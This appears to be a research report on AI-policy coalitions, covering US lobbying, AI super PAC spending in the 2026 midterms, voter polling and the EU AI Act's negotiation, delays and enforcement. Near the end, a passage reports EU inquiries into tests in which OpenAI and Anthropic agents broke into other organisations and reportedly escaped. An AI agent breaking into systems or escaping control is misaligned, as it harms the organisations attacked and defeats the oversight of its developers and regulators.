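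### Lobbying, grants and government jobs

Large companies rely heavily on lobbying. US law requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but they give only one total for all issues. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Meta's lobbying money goes on AI and how much on privacy or antitrust, so there is no reliable national total for lobbying on AI. According to Tech Policy Press, the number of organisations lobbying Congress on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024, but this counts a company that raised AI once the same as Meta, which has thirty lobbyists on the subject.

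Lobbying on AI is easier to track for companies that do little else. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic set records for lobbying by AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, according to Political Bytes (2026). In 2024, both had spent far less than Meta, which reported more than $24 million across all its issues that year.

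The coalitions draw on different sources of money, which partly explains why they use different routes:

| Coalition | Main sources of money | Main routes |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg and Anna Brockman, large technology companies | Lobbying, elections, senior government posts |
| X-risk advocates | Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic | Research grants, fellowships, elections |
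| Ethics-pragmatists | Foundations such as MacArthur and Ford, public budgets | Advice to agencies and legislators |
| Ethics-activists | Many of the same foundations, unions, small donors | Local campaigns, strikes, ballot measures |

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute has relied on a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the time. The ethics coalitions' funders have started to catch up. In October 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI, to be shared among education, culture, work and democracy. The money can pay for research but not for campaign advertisements, because American charities may not campaign for or against candidates.

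Donors can also pay for people to work in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards requiring licences for advanced AI, which the leading laboratories could afford more easily than their rivals. Congress never passed a licensing law. It has used outside fellows for decades because its offices employ few scientists.

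From January 2025 the accelerators had people in more senior posts. President Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his AI "czar" and hired Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as an AI policy adviser. Both could help write the administration's policy, whereas a fellow can brief a senator. Such jobs rarely outlast an administration, so no coalition can count on keeping them.

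Congress may soon offer another route to influence. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the members intend to ask their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to help work out what happened. Whoever supplies those contacts will have some influence over Congress's response, and that influence will not appear in campaign-finance records.

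### The campaign networks

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Dark money groups can spend on politics without naming their donors.

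Leading the Future, the accelerators' main network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against hostile candidates and for friendly ones in both parties. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future consists of a main super PAC, an affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), another for Republicans (American Mission), and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors.

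Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave the network $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving at $116 million, mainly to help Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million. More than half of what the two investors gave therefore went outside the AI network. That money probably earned them goodwill with the governing party on many subjects, so the network's budget understates the accelerators' resources.

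Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. It is run by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Scripps News (2026) found that its main fundraising group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the use of the company's money on elections. But the group can pay for research and lobbying with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

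Guardrails Alliance is newer and much smaller. It launched in June 2026 to counter industry groups such as Leading the Future, and describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. It is the closest thing the ethics-activists have to an election fund. Ethics-activists could reasonably point out that people who make money from AI paid for much of both larger networks.

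### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Leading the Future vary from about $10 million to $140 million because they measure different things. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) describes the network's early figure of $125 million as "commitments", which can include money donors have promised but not yet paid. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives the amount spent on primaries. The broadest spending figure comes from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried after the election.

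| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Commitments the network announced | NDTV Profit |
| $125 million | Commitments by the start of 2026 | Fox News |
| $50.3 million | Receipts of the main committee alone, from its filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | HR NEWS |
| At least $54 million | Spending over the whole campaign | NDTV Profit |
| $27.4 million | Spending on primaries | UA.News |
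| About $10 million | Spending on the general election | Stan |

The last two amounts add up to about $37 million, roughly $17 million less than the figure for the whole campaign. Staff, issue advertisements and state races probably account for much of the difference. For example, the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which is not a federal race. The filings are also hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

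Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. If Anthropic's ban on election spending covered all its gifts, the remaining $40 million or so that Scripps News found would not have covered that. Later donations might explain the gap, as might ads about AI policy that the group counts as midterm spending but that are not legally campaigning. The FEC records confirm a smaller amount. Sledge found the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, which leaves about $23 million for Public First after subtracting Leading the Future's $27.4 million.

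Molly White's *Tech Influence Watch*, which tracks FEC data, shows AI super PACs spending $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while the two networks' own totals add up to $117 million. The tracker also covers other committees, so more than $38 million of the networks' money must be outside the federal races it counts. White warns against adding together donations, committees' receipts and committees' spending, since they are the same money at three stages.

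This money is a small part of American campaign finance. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, the two parties and the main super PACs allied with their leaders raised about $3.5 billion, and Elon Musk alone gave more than $445 million.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerrold Nadler in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reports that Bores wasn't close to being the front-runner then and that the attack helped his campaign.

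Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million by including other groups that favour AI safety. The day before the vote, Piper's *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) argued that the attack had backfired because Bores had gained support during it. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. Bores came second of five candidates, and a supporter quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put the margin at a few thousand votes.

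The industry gained little from the result. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores, but Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored Bores's law, campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Fortune that Public First didn't get what it wanted either, because it could not claim to have elected a champion of its cause.

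Bores lost narrowly, but it is unclear from the race whether the $8 million spent against him caused his defeat, because in the same few months he also received free publicity as the industry's enemy and millions of dollars of friendly advertising. The attack may have lost him some votes, but without it he might never have received the publicity or the $15 million. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

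The attack may also have been meant to warn other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks the network wanted to intimidate them into avoiding AI safety altogether. Such a warning works only if legislators expect the network to attack again. An article on the website of Encode, which campaigned for the RAISE Act, quotes a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought another negative campaign on that scale was unlikely. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

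### Safe seats and win rates

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two of its races still uncalled, and that 10 of Public First's 17 did. These win rates of 85% and 59% are very weak evidence of which group spent its money better.

Most American congressional seats are safe for one party, so a group that backs the likely winners will have a good record even if its spending has no effect. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance. It should expect about 41 wins out of 48. A group that backs five of the safe candidates and 12 who each have a 43% chance should expect about ten wins out of 17. These odds are invented, but the two networks could have got their results in this way without changing any votes.

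A spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning to one party (White, *Election results*).

Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The races in which the AI groups took real risks are more informative:

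| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from two committees linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,428 from American Mission for Aaron Flint (Republican), and over $1 million from Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, and $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
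| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| California, 34th District | Over $1 million from Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat), and $300,000 for his opponent | Gomez lost |

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Stan and White, 2026) reports most of these amounts. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives the sums that Guardrails Alliance spent against Flint and Gomez, and UA.News reports the $300,000 for Gomez's opponent. Counts of the money behind Graham range from just over $2 million for American Mission alone to $4.8 million with Building the Future, a newer committee, included.

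Every Republican in the table lost, whichever AI group helped them, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than the AI money. Guardrails Alliance did well in these races, but two of its three targets were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The defeat of Gomez, a Democrat, is better evidence for its approach, though one race cannot show that its money beat him.

Public First has also had victories that will matter in Congress. Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans, helped write Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Public First also spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a Democratic leader on AI in the House, survive a close primary in North Carolina. Outside money is most likely to decide who goes to Congress when a safe seat has a close primary, because voters can't use party labels to choose between the candidates.

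### What voters said

Exit polls seem to show that AI was a major issue. Two thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that more than half of voters considered data centres a major factor, but not the most important issue.

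Other polling points more to the economy and Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on the president and found that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women said the cost of living was crucial to their vote. People who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Before the election, HR NEWS wrote that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes.

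The findings are compatible, because a voter asked about each issue separately can call prices, immigration and data centres all major factors. A voter might also oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, which are part of the cost of living. An exit poll cannot show how many votes AI decided, because it cannot establish how people would have voted if AI had not been an issue.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Overall, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Among the opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to prefer Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. However, dislike of Trump may explain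 both the opposition and the votes, since people may have turned against data centres because he praised them.

When people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. The ethics-activists' account of corporate power may persuade some of that 13%, but most of the opposition does not depend on it.

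### Did the money change anything?

Nobody has shown that AI money decided a general-election seat. The clearest large bet, on Graham, failed in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". This does not prove that the money hurt her. Donors sent much of it in the final weeks, partly because her seat already looked to be in danger.

Politicians' positions may have changed more than election results did, but the examples go both ways. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, stressed the need to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's line. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, and Donalds supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. It would be harder to see whether the spending had kept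 politicians silent. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* quotes a warning that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects the opposite, because he thinks members now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

A network needs fewer allies to block laws than to pass them. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so a bill they all support will still need four Republican votes. Donations that persuade a few senators to hold out for weaker rules may therefore matter more than any seat won in November.

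Researchers could use the new Congress's first votes on overriding state AI laws to test whether Leading the Future's support affects how members vote. They could compare members the network supported with similar members it did not, matching them by party, district and earlier statements on AI. Matching on earlier statements would help account for the possibility that the network simply chooses people who already agree with it. Even then, the sample would be small. With 41 supported members and the rest of Congress for comparison, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 23 percentage points or more, assuming that about half of all members favoured the proposal.

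The network's launch may be more useful for measuring fear. From August 2025, it gave state legislators who planned to run for Congress, but not their colleagues, a reason to avoid AI bills. If those legislators began sponsoring fewer such bills while their colleagues sponsored as many as ever, the threat probably worked. Researchers could find the bills in public records without asking anyone to admit fear.

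### The coalitions without a campaign fund

Guardrails Alliance spent about $3 million on the three races in the table, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on its whole campaign. Ethics-pragmatists have no election network of their own. Civil-rights groups and unions care about biased hiring software, but they also have to spend money on voting rights, wages and many other issues, and most foundations cannot fund campaigning.

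Activists have sometimes managed without much money because residents could vote on the issue directly. According to Talking Points Memo, voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio. People who live near a planned data centre know that it is coming, but résumé filters are harder to put on a ballot because rejected applicants rarely know that others share their complaint. Pragmatists who want to restore Colorado's duty of care will have to persuade legislators who also hear from much richer groups.

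## The coalitions in Europe

Pragmatists who want Colorado to restore its 2024 rules can point to the European Union's AI Act, adopted the same year, which still contains many of them. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All four coalitions tried to shape it, although the accelerators were weaker in Europe than in the United States until about 2024. X-risk advocates got the EU to adopt stronger powers over frontier models than any American state has, partly because rights groups joined their campaign. The rights groups won several bans but lost most of the argument over the use of AI by police and at borders, and in 2026 the EU postponed many of the protections they had won.

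### What companies, unions and campaigners wanted

Before drafting the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited comments on its plans between February and June 2020. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 of the 1,216 replies, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. Respondents had rated six concerns, such as discrimination and unsafe systems, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The table gives the study's estimated average ratings.

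| Type of respondent | Worry about AI | Importance of strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Unions, public authorities and others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Companies worried less and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry. Still, they rated most of the requirements as important, which few American accelerators would do. Technology companies and other companies wanted about equally strict rules.

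The ratings probably make companies look keener on regulation than they were, since a company can call human oversight very important and still oppose any costly version of it. In the same consultation, CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation". The scores also can't distinguish between industry's critics, because neither average includes a question about banning a use or losing control of a system. A pragmatist, an activist and an X-risk advocate could all have answered "very important" to every question. Unions have no score of their own, though one asked for a ban on software that makes decisions about workers and cannot explain them.

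Companies and the public disagreed more sharply about how much of AI the law should cover. In the Commission's report on the consultation, 55% of business respondents and 39% of citizens agreed that mandatory rules should apply only to high-risk systems (cited in Lima, Gasiola and colleagues, 2026). The Act mostly followed the business view.

Bakiner (2023) read 302 responses to the draft Act and found disagreements that ratings would miss. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise that respondents differed over what AI is and how it relates to society, whether law can or should steer technology, and how far law should intervene in scientific debates. These questions separate the four coalitions better than ratings would, because accelerators disagree with the other three about whether law should steer technology, and pragmatists disagree with activists about how AI relates to society.

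Lake's thesis found that the coalitions of 2020 cut across industry and civil society, and compared their beliefs with the final Act. Beliefs that could become an enforceable duty, such as oversight, were more visible in the Act than broad claims about ethics or Europe's place in the world. This seems plausible, because a legislator can require a company to keep records but not to share a vision. The comparison does not show that anyone's reply changed the text.

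*Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) compares the arguments of two very active campaign organisations, one from the older digital-rights movement and one from the newer, US-based groups that specialise in AI. The digital-rights organisation put fundamental rights at the centre of the Act, while the AI-focused one put existential and systemic risks there. In an earlier version of the paper, based on policy and campaign documents, Fenner attributes the difference to the institutions, structure and funding behind each kind of group. She expects one idea of risk to prevail because campaigners have so little influence in Brussels. However, two organisations chosen to illustrate a split among campaigners cannot show how deep it is, and the two sides worked together on general-purpose models.

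### Biometric surveillance

In July 2023 the European Parliament and the member governments began to negotiate the final text. ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people's rights* (2023) sets out what campaigners wanted. Their main demand was a full ban on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, whether police scan a crowd live or search recordings later. They also opposed a blanket exemption for national security and wanted developers and users of high-risk systems to publish assessments of the effects on people's rights. The statement therefore combines a ban of the kind American activists want with published assessments, a typical pragmatist instrument.

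The final Act forbids police to use biometric systems, such as facial recognition, to identify people in public places in real time, with some exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that allows this and, except in emergencies, prior permission from a court or independent authority. Under these rules, police could scan 100,000 people at a railway station to find ten murder suspects, but they could not do the same to find shoplifters. The rules on searching recordings are looser.

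In *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, Rodelli and Chander (2025), who lead the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, list what the campaign lost. Police and migration authorities have wide exemptions, governments can invoke national security to avoid the Act's main protections, and the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools but not at borders. They also cite Austria's use of facial recognition to track climate activists and Hungary's decision to allow it at Pride marches, and write that European legislators "ratified" these abuses. That is too strong in Hungary's case, where the practice may well break the Act because attending a march is not one of the serious crimes that justify live scanning. But a government can claim that it only searches recordings, which makes the practice harder to challenge.

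The campaign won some limits on AI. Since February 2025 the Act has banned social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaks these bans can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems, but not all, to assess the systems' effects on people's rights and send the results to a regulator.

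Companies did better on procedure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that vendors assess most high-risk systems themselves, and that only biometric identification needs an outside assessor. A vendor can also declare that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, a loophole that the 150 organisations had asked legislators to close. Legislators kept it, but the vendor must document its reasons and register the system, and the exception never covers profiling. If the hospital group's software scored applicants from their personal histories, its vendor probably could not use the exception.

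### Duties for general-purpose models

The Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use, so a model with no particular use fell outside it. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, proposed new articles to cover such models in its position paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*. It argued that people can apply these models to new areas faster than the EU can pass laws, and that responsibility for safety should not fall on European companies alone. Those companies had a reason to agree with the second point, because most of the leading developers were American.

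The institute soon found partners among the rights groups. In June, Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Uuk of the institute made the case together in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022). In October, ten organisations signed the Future of Life Institute's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). Eight were rights groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, and the other two were the institute and The Future Society, which works on AI governance.

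The letter's examples are extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaked personal data, and it does not mention extinction. It asks that developers of general-purpose systems meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and testing, before anyone builds on their systems. Suppose the hospital group's vendor had built its hiring software on a large language model that rated women's work histories lower. The vendor could test for the bias, but only the model's developer could examine the training data, and the same bias would affect every other product built on that model. A rights group and an X-risk advocate could both support the letter on these grounds, as in the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommend.

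Activists made the same demand in April 2023, when the AI Now Institute, DAIR and others published a brief, with more than 50 signatories, arguing that the EU's AI Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Ethics researchers had attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter only weeks earlier, but both sides asked the EU for the same provision.

Industry resisted strict rules. Tallberg and colleagues report that about 150 executives signed an open letter in June 2023 warning that Europe would miss its chance to catch up in technology. According to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, the associations asked negotiators later that year for lighter duties on general-purpose systems. They wanted developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others did with a model. In November, France, Germany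 and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most powerful models.

The result was a compromise. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Future of Life Institute therefore got binding duties for the models that worried it most, but not the full high-risk requirements for all general-purpose models. Its recommendations to the negotiators had also covered outside assessments (Future of Life Institute, 2023), but the Act leaves most assessment to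 developers.

### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how developers should test for systemic risk, so the Commission asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft a code of practice. They finished it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Companies can sign the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused.

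Critics cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* complain that companies had better access to the drafting of the code than civil society did. That access did not necessarily give companies more influence, since the safety chapter gives X-risk advocates more than any American company's lobbyists would have offered them. Rights groups have more reason to worry, because none of the code's three chapters deals mainly with discrimination. However, companies are more likely to sign a code they helped to shape, and without signatures the Commission would have to judge each company's methods separately.

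### Who delayed the high-risk rules

European opponents of strict rules gained ground in 2024. Before then, trade associations and start-up groups such as France Digitale made much of their case, warning that the Act would burden young companies, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). Then Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report blaming Europe's slow growth partly on regulation, and the Commission made competitiveness a priority. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to weaken its technology laws. European accelerators talk more about keeping up with America and China, and rarely about a duty to speed up history, as some e/acc followers do.

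In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties until it had confirmed that technical standards were ready. The proposal was part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus, which rights groups opposed. Rodelli and Chander had warned three months earlier that Brussels was about to dilute the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Parliament and the member governments rejected the Commission's condition and chose fixed dates. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on hiring, lending and policing would have begun.

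| Part of the Act | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated child abuse material and on sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

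The official reason for the delay was that standards and national authorities were late. This is partly convincing, since a vendor can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay also gave industry much of what it had asked for, and the amended rules on older systems make the delay more valuable to industry. If the hospital group's vendor sold its software before December 2027 and never significantly changed the design, the high-risk duties would not apply to a private hospital's copy. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

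The rights assessments are also delayed until December 2027, while the duties that the Future of Life Institute had lobbied for started on time. This gives some support to Fenner's prediction that one idea of risk would win. But the difference may have arisen because the code for general-purpose models was ready and the high-risk standards were not, rather than from a preference for one kind of harm. The new ban on sexual images is also a reason for caution, because it addresses a present harm, mostly to women and girls. Unlike Colorado, the EU has kept its duties in law, and companies will have to meet them unless legislators act again.

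### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. However, the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

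The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that more than 30 companies received requests, nearly one for each member of the evaluation unit. In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the tests in which their agents had broken into other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

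The case could depend on whether the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale covers the break-ins, as some lawyers think it does. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading makes sense as policy, because an escaped agent can do as much damage as a product on sale. But no court has ruled on it, and a company could argue that it never put the model on the market.

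X-risk groups want the Commission to go further. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other groups ask for the full range of sanctions and for staff who can check what developers claim. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, takes a position somewhere between the coalitions. She suspects some of the industry's warnings about extinction are marketing, but says a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not release it.

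### What is different about Europe

European campaigners can rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the institutions that write the law, so a group that opposes facial recognition can argue that a weak rule would be unlawful as well as unfair. The EU's AI Act also avoids much of the American dispute over preemption because it applies directly in all member countries, although national authorities enforce much of it.

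Money has less influence on elections to the European Parliament than on American ones, and no AI super PAC spends millions there against a hostile legislator. Companies and campaigners compete instead through consultations, meetings and advisory bodies. In a consultation on the Act's banned practices and its definition of AI, industry supplied about 47% of the responses and ordinary citizens under 6%, according to CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank. Advisory posts are more evenly shared. Members of the Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from a digital-rights group and one from an AI company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs the Act's scientific panel. American X-risk advocates have had to rely much more on donors for access to such decisions.

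There is little comparable research on Asia, Africa or Latin America, even though Brazil and South Korea have debated broad AI laws of their own. Tallberg and colleagues suggest similar studies of the African Union, the United Nations and other international bodies. Researchers could start with the replies to the Brazilian and South Korean governments' consultations, but they should not assume they will find the same four groups. In a country that imports nearly all its AI, campaigners and companies might agree that dependence on foreign developers is the main problem, but disagree about whether to regulate those developers or replace them.
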